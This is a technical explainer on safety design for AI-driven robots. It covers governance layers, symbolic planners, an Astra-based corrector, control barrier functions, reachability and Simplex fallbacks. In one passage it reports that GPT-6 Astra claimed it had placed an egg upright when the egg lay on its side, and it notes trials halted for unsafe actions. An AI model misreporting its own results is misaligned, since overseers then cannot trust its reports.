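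| The cup slips in the gripper | Force and movement at the fingertips | Milliseconds | A broken cup and a wet floor | Training of the fast grip controller |
| The robot puts the cup on the power strip | What the objects are, and that liquid near electricity is dangerous | Several seconds | Electric shock or fire | Between planner and policy |
| The camera image freezes while the arm moves | Whether the images change as the joints move | A few tenths of a second | A spill or a collision | Between policy and motors |

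The safeguard has about a quarter of a second to react when a person one metre away is walking towards the arm. The person and the arm approach each other at 2.5 metres per second and cover 0.4 metres during braking. That leaves 0.6 metres, or 0.24 seconds, before braking must start. A distance sensor can meet that deadline.

The slipping cup is the least harmful hazard, so the designer can accept a safeguard that is part of the learned controller rather than independent of it. A separate cap on gripping force would still be sensible, because a controller that learns to tighten its grip could crush the cup or a finger.

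The safeguard against putting the cup on the power strip is harder to place than the report's table suggests. The plan says only to take the cup to the table, so a check of the plan would find nothing wrong. If the policy then puts the cup down on the power strip along the way, that check has already finished and can't catch the mistake. The designer could require the policy to request a new step before it releases the cup anywhere other than the table, so that the reasoning model can check the chosen spot against a current image. This takes a few seconds, but the robot can hold the cup while it waits.

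When the camera freezes, the safeguard has to block the policy's commands and hand control to a fallback controller that works without the camera. A safety filter that locates obstacles with the same camera would not help, because its obstacle positions would also be out of date.

### Gemini Robotics 2

In Google DeepMind's July 2026 system, a reasoning model named Gemini Robotics ER 2 directs a VLA. The reasoning model outputs only text, so it cannot move a joint by itself. According to Google's developer guide *Robotics with streaming*, the developer declares each robot action, such as navigating or grasping, as a function. The model calls a function by name, and the developer's program carries out the call. That program is a convenient place for a check between planner and policy, because every request passes through it in readable form.

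The interface is less suitable for emergencies. It accepts at most one video frame per second, and a frame does not trigger a response unless a text or audio prompt accompanies it. Google's example sends a prompt every second, so a person who steps in just after a frame may go unnoticed for a second plus the model's response time. Google also tells developers to make the model wait for each physical action to finish before it chooses the next. If the only way to stop the robot is another function on the same list, the stop might have to wait for the motion it should interrupt. A developer should provide a stop that a separate program can trigger at any time.

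In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. They put its latency below one second, but *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture*, an independent article, notes that Google has not disclosed the delay from camera to action. Google DeepMind warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written for the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, that its models' ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A safety-rated system is one that engineers have assessed against a reliability standard. The model card for ER 2, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work.

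Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for the version that runs on the robot, recommends reasoning models for semantic safety and low-level controllers for avoiding collisions, keeping balance and controlling force. It also recommends hardware-specific functional safety mechanisms, which protect against faults in the robot's electronics and software. This division fits the stopping-distance calculation well. It also leaves much of the work to whoever builds the robot, because the models provide only some of these safeguards.

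DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese: each has holes, but together they block most accidents. The comparison works only if the safeguards have different weaknesses. If ER 2 both checks the plan and watches for people, one misreading of the scene could cause both safeguards to fail.

### Helix 02

Figure's Helix 02 has three networks. System 2 is the slow model that sets goals, and Figure does not give its rate. System 1 produces joint targets 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while handling balance and contact.

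System 0 issues about five commands for every new target from System 1. Figure says System 0 ensures every motion is executed "smoothly, safely, and stably", but its listed inputs are joint state and base motion, with no camera. It can respond to a stumble within milliseconds, but it cannot detect a person before touching them. That detection has to happen in System 1, System 2 or a part that Figure's announcement does not mention. The announcement describes no separate safety filter or hardware stop, though the robots may have them.

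A high output rate does not guarantee fast reactions either. System 1 produces a target every 5 milliseconds, but its reaction time also includes the time it takes to capture and process an image, and Figure does not report how long that takes.

Helix 02 also has fewer places where a designer can add a check. System 2 passes its goals to System 1 as latents, which are lists of numbers that the networks learn to use and a person cannot read. A program could look for "put the cup on the power strip" in a function call to Gemini's VLA, but could not easily find it in latents. The designer could check the spoken instruction before it reaches System 2, but this would miss errors that System 2 introduces. The designer could also check the joint targets before they reach System 0, but these give positions and speeds without the purpose of the movement.

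### A separate governance layer

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving permissions, monitoring, recovery and human approval out of the robot's planner and policy into a separate layer. Each skill, such as grasping, has a record of its preconditions, required permissions, risk level and whether the robot can undo it. When the planner requests a skill, the layer checks the record against rules for the current environment, then allows, modifies or refuses the request, or refers it to a person. While the skill runs, a monitor looks for problems such as excessive force or a person coming close, and can pause the robot or start a recovery routine.

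The main argument for this design is practical. Engineers can test the layer by sending it forbidden requests, without running the policy. They can also change the rules without retraining anything, so the same grasping skill might run at full speed in simulation and more slowly and gently in a home. If the layer is the only route to the motors, no request can bypass its checks, although a badly written rule can still let an unsafe request through.

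Qin and colleagues tested the governance layer in simulation, on an arm with a mobile base. It blocked 96.2% of unauthorised requests, the same share as two designs that check requests only before execution. Those designs detected none of the violations that arose once a skill was running, whereas the governance layer detected 61.3%. This supports continuing to monitor after approval, but it is little evidence of how well a real monitor would do, because the researchers chose the probability that their simulated monitor would detect each violation, with an average of 60%.

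The lowest detection rate, 24.8%, was for people coming too close. The monitor used that signal in only one of its four settings, the one for spaces shared with people. In practice, an operator could cause the same failure by configuring a robot for an empty workshop and then letting in a visitor.

The layer's main limitation is that it has only the skill's record, the rules and the measurements the monitor receives. A request to put down the cup might satisfy every precondition because the arm is ready and the cup is in the gripper. The layer will then approve the request even if the cup would land on a power strip, unless someone has marked the strip as forbidden or added a part that can recognise it. Speed is a smaller problem. The checks before execution took less than a microsecond in simulation, and Qin and colleagues expect message passing on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds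 per call.

The design also assumes that the robot's behaviour is divided into separate skills. Within one skill, a learned policy may issue hundreds of motor commands without the layer approving each one. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that maps images directly to motion may offer no skills to approve, in which case the layer would have to limit speeds or where the arm may move. For reflexes such as last-moment collision avoidance, they recommend safeguards in the controller or the hardware.

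The layer can also crash, and the designer must then choose between letting the robot continue unsupervised and halting it. Qin and colleagues halt it, but acknowledge that this can cause failures when timing matters. Stopping a robot while it tilts a pan of hot oil is dangerous, for example, so the robot needs a fallback controller that can level the pan without going through the layer.

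## Dividing a task into steps

A governance layer can approve or refuse a skill, but another part of the robot has to choose and order the skills. That part could be a symbolic planner, which searches for a sequence of named steps, or a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A robot can also leave the order to its learned policy instead of using a planner.

### How a symbolic planner works

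Engineers usually describe actions to a planner in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Picking something up might look like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?i - item ?s - surface)
  :precondition (and (gripper-empty) (robot-at ?s) (on ?i ?s))
  :effect (and (holding ?i)
               (not (gripper-empty))
               (not (on ?i ?s))))
```

The planner replaces the words that have question marks with a particular item and surface. The preconditions require that the gripper is empty, the robot is at the surface, and the item is on that surface. The effects add the fact that the robot is holding the item and delete the facts that the gripper is empty and that the item is on the surface.

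The planner represents the whole kitchen as a set of such facts. In the notation of Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, the robot may take action $a$ in state $s$ if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, meaning that every precondition is in the set. The next state is

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a),$$

which is the old set without the deleted facts and with the new ones.

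Suppose the robot is at the worktop with an empty gripper, the cup of milk is on the worktop, and the goal is `(on cup table)`. The robot could first pick up the cup or go to the table. If it goes to the table first, it cannot pick up the cup, which is still on the worktop. If it picks up the cup and then goes to the table, the preconditions of `put-down` hold, and the effect of that action is the goal, so the planner has found a three-step plan. In a kitchen with dozens of objects, the number of possible sequences is enormous, so planners use a rough estimate, such as how many goal facts are still false, to decide which sequences to try first.

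A program then hands each step to a learned skill. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang et al., 2026) tests a system with separate diffusion policies for each kind of action. Each policy receives only the positions, relative to the gripper, of the objects that matter for the step, and runs until it reaches a learned stopping condition. With a VLA, the program could instead turn `(pick-up cup worktop)` into the instruction "pick up the cup". In both designs the planner assumes that the skill will produce the stated effects. If the cup slips and nothing checks for that, the robot will still move to the table and try to put the cup down.

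A PDDL plan usually leaves out the geometry, so the milk plan is valid even if a kettle blocks the arm's path to the cup. Task and motion planning, which TiPToP uses, searches for the steps and the arm's motions together, so it can add a step that moves the kettle if no clear path exists. Behaviour trees help with changes while the robot is working. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and skills in branches, and a program goes through it many times a second. If "holding the cup" becomes false on the way to the table, the program switches back to the branch for picking up the cup without computing a new plan.

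### The Tower of Hanoi comparison

Duggan and colleagues ran the Tufts University experiment that Marcus cites in favour of symbolic planning. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack from one place to another, one piece at a time, without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. In their version, a simulated arm moves numbered blocks between three marked areas.

One study compared a symbolic planner paired with learned skills against π0, an openly available vision-language-action model (VLA) from Physical Intelligence. The researchers trained two versions of π0. One received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" and had to learn the order of moves from demonstrations. The other received one short command at a time, such as "Pick the red block", from a plan that was always correct, so any errors it made would be in carrying out moves rather than choosing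 them.

A script generated all the demonstrations. The VLAs trained on 300 episodes, half of them complete three-block games and half starting from other legal arrangements. The system with the planner trained on 50 demonstrations of picking up and placing a single block, and none showed a solution to the puzzle. All the systems received the same two camera views and the gripper's position, orientation and finger positions.

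| | Planner with learned skills | VLA alone | VLA given a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

None of the systems had trained on four-block games. Both VLAs tended to start as they would in the three-block game, by moving the top block to the right, although with four blocks it should go to the middle. The VLA with the correct plan made this mistake even when given the right instruction, so a planner is of little use when the policy that carries out its steps does not follow instructions.

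Training each VLA took more than a day and a half and used roughly 80 times as much energy as training the planner-based system, which took 34 minutes. The 68.5 megajoules used to train a VLA is about 19 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few dollars, so the saving would matter little to someone training one robot once. The difference in power use during operation matters more if the robot runs on a battery. The VLAs drew about 115 watts on average, while the planner-based system drew 19 because it needed no graphics processor.

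### How errors add up

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves with $n$ blocks, which is 7 for three blocks and 15 for four. If each move succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of completing $m$ moves is $p^m$.

With a 99% success rate per move, the planner's system should finish 93% of three-block games and 86% of four-block games. It finished 95% and 78%. The VLA without a plan succeeded on 87% of moves, so it should finish 38% and 12%, and it finished 34% and 0%. The VLA with the plan succeeded on 59.6% of moves, so it should finish about 3% of three-block games and almost no four-block games. It finished none of either.

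A difference of 12 percentage points on a single move is therefore enough to produce most of the gap between 95% and 34%. This agrees with Duggan and colleagues' observation that in the three-block games the VLA mostly failed by missing its target positions, not by choosing the wrong order. Planning matters more clearly with four blocks, where the formula predicts that the VLA would win about one game in eight if it knew the order of moves, but it won none.

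The independence assumption is false here, though, so the close match at three blocks is partly luck. The VLA often failed within the first few moves, but when it got past them it usually finished the game. Some starting arrangements were probably harder than others, which would give early and later failures a common cause.

The formula also shows how much retries help. Suppose the robot notices every failed move and can retry it once, with the same 87% chance of success. Its success rate per move rises to 98.3%, and its chance of finishing 15 moves rises from 12% to 77%. Retrying only works if the robot can still reach the block after the failure, and in other tasks some failures, such as dropping a cup of milk, can't be fixed by trying again.

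### Whether a puzzle is a fair test

The Tower of Hanoi suits a symbolic planner unusually well because it has a few fixed rules, all the pieces are in view, and the player can undo any move. A kitchen suits one less well because it has no complete list of rules, and some objects, such as the milk, may be hidden behind a closed door.

The two systems also differed in more than planning. The planner's system had a separately trained detector that located the blocks, and its skills used positions measured from the gripper. These differences probably explain much of its advantage on a single move, where there is nothing to plan. A newer VLA that managed 99% of single moves could do about as well as the planner's system with three blocks. The result for the VLA with a correct plan is odd, because π0's developers had found that dividing long tasks into short commands improved performance. Duggan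 and colleagues suggest that the variety of blocks and positions within each type of command made the VLA's movements less precise.

Some of the conditions favoured the VLAs, which had six times as many demonstrations and training data that included the three-block game used to test them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a policy can learn a sequence without learning the rule behind it, and that a planner with the rule can extend the sequence to a longer task. It is weak evidence about housework, and Duggan and colleagues recommend the approach for jobs with explicit procedures, such as industrial assembly.

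### Where the symbols come from

A planner's guarantee holds only if the facts it receives are true. If the robot records a cup as empty when it contains milk, the planner can produce a valid plan to put the cup away in a cupboard. This is the grounding problem. Small errors compound here too. If a plan depends on 20 facts and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, all 20 are right only 82% of the time.

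Engineers have traditionally written the symbols by hand. They decide which facts to define, how each action changes them, and how a program tests whether each is true. Some tests are easy to write, since the distance between the gripper's fingers, for example, is a good indication of whether it is holding something. A test for whether a cup is clean is much harder to write, and the planner cannot consider a fact that nobody defined.

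Vision-language models can now read many of these facts from images. In *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026), an engineer supplies the kinds of objects and relations, along with a few examples. The model first lists the objects, then fills in a form that accepts only relations between objects on the list. This prevents the model from calling the same block "red" in one fact and "red block" in another, but the model can still fill in the form incorrectly.

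The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses true facts or adds false ones. On photographs of real blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score of 1.00 for relations. In simulated kitchens it identified every object but scored 0.85 for relations, because the objects were small and hard to tell apart.

The facts helped even when they were imperfect. With a smaller Gemini model reading the images, search over the symbols solved all the puzzles in one version of the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 40% when the model wrote the whole plan itself. In the kitchens, the success rates were 60% and 40%, respectively. *SYMBOLIZER* does not require anyone to write down the effects of each action, but it relies on a simulator to supply them, and few real kitchens have an accurate one.

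Azirar and colleagues also found that a common repair method can reduce accuracy. ViLaIn, an older system, sends the planner's errors back to the language model and asks for a correction. On the photographs of blocks, two rounds of correction lowered the F1 score for the goal from 1.00 to 0.80. The model revised the problem without checking the scene again, so its changes could make the problem easier to solve without making it more accurate. A robot that cannot find a plan should take another picture before it changes its list of facts.

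Albinhassan and colleagues built a system that gathers more observations. A vision-language model chooses where to look in a simulated home, and a separate program decides which facts to accept. For example, the program records that an apple is in the fridge only if several views support this or the robot successfully interacts with the apple there. A language model then writes the plan. A PDDL model blocks any word that could not continue an allowed action, and a search program compares possible plans.

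With a model of only 4 billion parameters, the system completed 94.5% of tasks in one household simulator, VirtualHome, and 90.3% in another, ALFWorld. A 27-billion-parameter model that chose each action directly from the images completed 62.5% and 26.9%. Gemini 3 Flash, also choosing actions directly, completed 91.0% and 50.8%, so some of the advantage disappears as general models improve.

The researchers then tested the 27-billion-parameter version with parts removed. In ALFWorld, its success rate was 32.3% when it blocked disallowed actions without searching, 29.2% when it searched without blocking, and 95.5% when it did both. An allowed action may not help complete the task, and much of the search is wasted if it keeps trying impossible actions.

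Most of the remaining failures came from perception. In ALFWorld, about 4.5% of tasks failed because the system recorded the scene wrongly, such as by overlooking a fork that blended into the tabletop. Only 1% failed after the system had a usable description. The tests left out some hard parts of a real robot's job. The goals came from the simulators' symbolic descriptions, not from a person's request, and each action was a single command with no motor control.

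Robots can also learn symbols from demonstrations, as the system with the planner did in the Tower of Hanoi experiment. A person labelled the actions in the 50 demonstrations and recorded how their starting and ending states connected. A program merged redundant states, and a logic solver worked out facts, preconditions and effects that fit the resulting graph, so nobody had to write the rule about larger and smaller blocks. But the solver can only find distinctions that the demonstrations contain. If every demonstration uses a cup with a lid, the robot can't learn from them that an open cup needs different handling.

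### General models that plan, correct or control

A language model that chooses among a robot's skills, as in SayCan, needs no list of preconditions and can draw on general knowledge. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) gives the example of working out that a placemat makes a poor rag. But nothing guarantees that the model's plan is possible. When Duggan and colleagues asked GPT-5 for Tower of Hanoi plans, 84% were optimal and 16% were invalid, and each took about a minute. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans. GPT-5 is now old and a newer model would probably do better, but a program with the PDDL rules can check every step of a proposed plan in a fraction of a second.

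Astra can also output the movements themselves. The robot company Galbot compared several ways of using this ability in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026). In one, Astra controls the arm directly by giving target positions for the gripper. In another, the VLA π0.5 proposes the next 50 actions, and Astra either lets the robot execute up to 15 of them or replaces them with its own short correction.

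On ten two-armed tasks from the simulated benchmark RoboDojo, this combination succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts (48%) and Astra alone in 13 (26%). Published results for π0.5 alone correspond to about 16%. In the combined system, the policy made most of the movements. Astra supplied only 14% of them and mainly helped by changing the target or preparing a grasp.

In one attempt at stacking disks with robot hands, the policy was about to release a disk that was still above the stack. Astra corrected this by delaying the release, moving the disk down until it touched the stack, and then letting the policy open the hand. In effect, it checked a precondition for release that nobody had written down. However, the combined system completed this task in only 5 of 10 trials. In one of the successful trials, Astra's corrections moved the disk away from its destination until the policy took over again.

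The combination is worse than Astra alone when the policy is poorly suited to the task. π0.5 had trained on the RoboDojo tasks, but not on a set of ten simpler tasks. On those ten, π0.5 succeeded in 36% of attempts, the combination in 92%, and Astra alone in 98%. Galbot found the same pattern in simulated kitchens. The combination did better than Astra alone on tasks that π0.5 had trained on, but when steps were combined in new ways, it succeeded in 36% of attempts and Astra alone in 56%. Over all 75 kitchen attempts, the combination succeeded 29 times and Astra alone 25 times, a difference that could easily be chance.

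A corrector can also spoil a task that the policy would have completed. The policy alone put a mug in place at a coffee machine in three of five attempts, and neither system with Astra succeeded once. In another test, Astra reported that it had placed an egg upright when the egg was on its side. A designer should therefore run the policy alone from the same starting positions before concluding that a corrector helps.

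Other researchers have tested whether Astra needs a learned policy below it. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra positioned the gripper directly and completed 92.1% of 800 simulated tasks that required memory, such as counting. Another team reported 79.1% on the same benchmark for a three-level system that used Astra as a planner. An extra layer can apparently lose information that the planner had, although the teams did not run a matched comparison.

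These tasks involved fairly simple movements. In *VICTR* (2026), a small pilot study, Astra put a square onto a peg in one of five attempts and never completed a sorting task. The researchers concluded that Astra already reasons and plans well enough for manipulation, and that physical execution is the bottleneck. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) found that Astra outperformed 40 public policies on the full RoboDojo benchmark, but its success rate was only 22.5%. The researchers stopped their trials on a real robot because of unsafe actions.

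According to *JustRUA* (2026), NVIDIA's Astranomy study also tests Astra as the policy itself and has it output action chunks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that fixed chunks of four actions lowered Astra's success rate by about 4 percentage points compared with one action per call. When Astra chose the length of each chunk, from one to four actions, success rose by about 4 points, but Astra used more than twice as many tokens as with fixed chunks.

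Delay is the strongest argument against having a general model control every movement. In the memory tasks, each call took an average of 18.3 seconds, and the simulator was paused while the model ran. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that Astra took about nine times as long per task as specialised policies on several benchmarks, and more than 28 minutes per task on RoboDojo. Astra still adds delay when it only corrects a policy, because it has to review each proposal. In Galbot's RoboDojo test, combining Astra with a policy used 55% as many tokens as direct control, although Astra supplied only a seventh of the movements.

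*How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that a newer mode shortens the delay by generating tokens up to eight times faster. If the whole 18.3 seconds was spent generating tokens, a call would now take about 2.3 seconds. That is fast enough to choose the next step while the robot waits, but far too slow to catch a slipping cup. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model might eventually both reason and act well. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, objected that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on the robot, so the robot would still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed. Faster models would fix the slow reactions sooner than they would remove the need for a local model.

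### Choosing a planner

A designer can begin by estimating how often the whole task will succeed, which is the policy's success rate on a single step raised to the power of the number of steps. If the estimate is high enough, and the policy was trained on the sequences it will need to perform, the robot does not need a planner. If the estimate is too low, the designer should improve the skills or add retries, because a planner cannot make a poor grasp succeed. A planner is worthwhile when the steps work separately but the robot does them in the wrong order, or when the robot will need to perform longer sequences than it was trained on.

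A symbolic planner is the better choice when someone can write down the rules or the robot can learn them from demonstrations, and the sensors can reliably establish the facts. Loading a dishwasher in a fixed order is one example. A general model is better when requests vary too much for anyone to list the rules, the robot can safely wait, and people can undo its mistakes. If the robot also has a policy trained on the movements involved, the general model should choose or correct the steps and leave most of the movement to that policy. When only some rules are known, a general model can propose the plan and a PDDL program can reject steps that break those rules.

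The clearest sign that a robot needs a planner is that it performs each step well but skips steps, repeats them, or fails when someone adds one more object. A symbolic planner is the wrong choice if engineers keep adding exceptions, or if the robot often reports that a task is impossible when a person can see how to do it. If valid plans often fail, the likely cause is bad grounding, which a better planner will not fix.

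A general model is the wrong choice if the robot spends most of its time waiting for the model, or if the policy succeeds more often without the model's corrections. It is also unnecessary if it produces the same plan every day, since an engineer could write that plan once and have a program check it.

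## Keeping motion within physical limits

A robot can follow a correct plan and still move dangerously, for example by swinging its arm too fast past someone while carrying milk to the table. Engineers usually write the physical limits as inequalities for a safety filter to enforce. Enforcing them is difficult because a robot that is currently within all its limits may already be unable to avoid breaking one.

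### Safe sets

Suppose the only limit is that the arm must stay at least 0.2 metres from a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the set of all states that satisfy such limits the constraint set. A state includes speeds as well as positions. The paper gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it cannot stop before it reaches the wall.

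The safe set is smaller. It contains only the states from which a controller can keep the robot within its limits indefinitely, using the brakes and motors it really has. If an arm approaches a person at speed $v$, can brake at $a$ and is at distance $x$, it can stop in time only if

$$v \le \sqrt{2a(x-0.2)}.$$

If its brakes can slow it by only 1 metre per second squared, an arm half a metre from the person can approach at no more than 0.77 metres per second. At 1.0 metre per second, the arm needs 0.5 metres to stop but is only 0.3 metres from the limit, so even under full braking it will cross the limit about 0.37 seconds later.

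According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no limit now can lead to a state where disaster is unavoidable. A filter therefore has to check more than the next position. After every command, the robot must still have a safe continuation, meaning a further sequence of commands that keeps it within its limits. The robot always has one if the filter only allows commands that keep it in the safe set. Control theorists call a set "forward invariant" when a system that starts in it never leaves.

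### Control barrier functions

One way to keep a robot in a safe set is to describe the set with a single function $h$ of the robot's state. The function is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The robot stays safe as long as $h$ never drops below zero.

According to Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, the mathematician Nagumo worked out in the 1940s what this requires: whenever $h = 0$, its rate of change must not be negative. A filter built on that rule alone would do nothing until the arm reached the edge, then demand an instant stop. A control barrier function applies a gentler condition everywhere in the set:

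$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

When $h$ is large, the robot may approach the edge quickly, and the permitted rate falls to zero as $h$ does. If the robot always approaches as fast as the condition allows, $h(t) = h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which gets closer to zero but never reaches it.

The filter has to turn this into a condition on the motor command $u$. For many robots, engineers can write the motion as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $x$ is the state, $f$ describes how it changes without a command and $g$ describes the effect of the command. The chain rule then gives $dh/dt = \nabla h \cdot (f + gu)$. At every control step, the filter looks for the command closest to the policy's request that satisfies the condition:

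$$\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. If there is only one condition and no bound on the motors, a short formula gives the answer and the robot needs no solver.

Let $x$ now be just the distance to the person, with $h = x - 0.2$ metres. The command is $u = dx/dt$, which is negative when the arm approaches, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. The condition becomes $u \ge -2(x - 0.2)$. Suppose the policy requests an approach at 1.0 metre per second. The filter leaves this command unchanged until the arm is within 0.7 metres of the person. It limits the approach to 0.6 metres per second at 0.5 metres, and to 0.1 metres per second at 0.25 metres. An arm that is 0.5 metres away is still 0.24 metres away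 one second later.

If the policy also commands sideways motion, the filter does not change that part, because sideways motion does not reduce the distance to the person at that instant. The arm can therefore slide past the person instead of stopping in front of them.

The choice of $\alpha$ must take into account how hard the arm can brake. While the filter is slowing the arm, the arm decelerates at $\alpha$ times its speed, so the arm in the example must initially brake at 2 metres per second squared. If $\alpha$ were 10 per second, the filter would not act until 0.3 metres, but the arm would then have to brake at 10 metres per second squared. If the arm cannot brake that hard, the guarantee no longer holds.

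Most robots also control force or acceleration, not speed. The command then has no immediate effect on $dh/dt$, so the filter has nothing to constrain. Ames and colleagues solve this by constraining the second derivative of $h$, which the command does affect. In simulation, they used two functions like $h$ to make a two-legged robot named DURUS walk across stepping stones. The functions kept the swinging foot between two circles, so that it could only come down on the next stone.

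Limits can also depend on what the objects are. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models for Semantically Safe Dual-Robot Control* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) places a barrier filter after a VLA that controls two arms. A language model identifies unsafe arrangements, such as liquid above electronics, and the filter keeps the robot out of regions where they would occur. This could keep the milk away from the power strip, but only if the language model recognises the hazard.

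### Reachability and predictive safety filters

The designer still has to find a suitable $h$, which is easy for a single distance but hard for an arm with seven joints and limited motors. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes the safe set from a description of the robot's motion and a list of unsafe states.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain the method as a game between two players. One chooses the robot's commands and tries to avoid the unsafe states. The other controls everything uncertain, such as a person's movements, and tries to force the robot into them. Working backwards in time from the unsafe states, a program computes how close the robot would come to them from each starting state if both players played as well as possible. The safe set contains the states from which the second player cannot force a violation. The program also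 computes the best avoiding command in each state, so a filter can leave the policy alone until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, then apply that command.

Programs usually do this on a grid that covers every combination of the state variables. With 100 points per variable, a problem with one distance and one speed needs 10,000 points. An arm with seven joints has a position and a speed for each, which makes 14 variables and $10^{28}$ points. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables. Engineers can sometimes split a large problem into several small ones. They can also train a neural network to approximate the answer, as the DeepReach method does, but then they have to check that the network has not marked unsafe states as safe.

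A predictive safety filter does not need the grid because it plans only from the robot's current state. At every control step, an optimiser searches for a short sequence of commands that keeps every predicted state within the limits and ends in a state where the robot can safely remain, such as at rest. Among these sequences, it picks the one whose first command is closest to the policy's command. The robot executes only that first command, and then the optimiser searches again. If it finds no new sequence, the robot can carry out the rest of the previous one, which already ends safely.

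Adding variables increases the computation much less for the optimisation than for the grid. For the seven-joint arm, planning 20 steps ahead involves 14 state variables and 7 commands per step, or 420 unknowns. With a linear model of the motion, doubling the number of variables typically makes each solution take about eight times as much computation, whereas on a grid it squares the number of points. However, a predictive filter has to finish within every control cycle, while a reachability program can do its work in advance. With a nonlinear model, the solver may also fail to find a safe sequence even when one exists.

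Staying within limits is not always enough, because a car can weave from side to side indefinitely without leaving its lane. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds conditions that make the system settle, and demonstrates them on a driver-assistance task where the car must follow a reference path.

Both methods need a model of how the robot and its surroundings move. When engineers can't write one down, they can try to compute the filter inside a learned world model.

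### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture uses a switching rule to choose which of two controllers runs the robot, instead of searching for a safe command. One controller is untrusted and could be a learned policy. The other is a fallback simple enough for engineers to verify.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rule that checks each of the policy's commands in simulation. A program predicts the state the robot would reach after one step of the command, then simulates the fallback controller from that state for a fixed number of steps. If the simulated robot stays within its limits and ends in a state where the fallback controller can hold it, the real robot executes the command. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over immediately, which is safe because the previous command passed the same check.

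Engineers therefore do not have to compute the safe set or analyse the policy, and they can retrain the policy without repeating the proof. But the rule accounts only for escapes that the fallback controller can perform. If that controller can only brake in a straight line, it will take over in situations where the robot could have swerved. Adding manoeuvres reduces these unnecessary takeovers. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three newer filters of this kind by the set of states in which each does not override the main controller.

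The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects pilots. In May 2016, when the system had been on F-16s for less than two years, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

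Here the untrusted controller was the unconscious pilot. The fallback controller has one manoeuvre, in which it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system repeatedly predicts the path of that manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over when the path plus a buffer would touch the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. In a 1995 study of what counts as unnecessary, pilots dived at the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider a takeover a nuisance if it came less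 than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system also stays inactive during landings and when a part it depends on has failed.

Auto GCAS is good evidence that a simple, verified manoeuvre can protect a machine whose main controller nobody can verify. But its task is easier than a household robot's, because terrain is stationary and already mapped. A kitchen robot has to detect the people around it with its own sensors, and they may walk into the path of its escape manoeuvre.

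A car can apply the same idea with two complete driving stacks. A learned stack turns camera images into a trajectory, while a classical stack tracks objects, predicts their movements and plans by written rules. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model that could serve as the learned stack. The model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a trajectory on an automotive computer. At 30 metres per second, the car travels about 5 metres in that time, so the classical stack should check the trajectory against newer measurements than the model used.

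The classical stack can keep driving after it takes over, so the car does not have to stop in the middle of a motorway. But the two stacks will often disagree even when neither is wrong. One might overtake a cyclist while the other waits behind. If the car switched whenever they disagreed, it might start to overtake and then brake beside the cyclist, which is worse than either plan. The Simplex rule avoids many such switches because it requires only that the learned trajectory leave the classical stack a safe way to take over.

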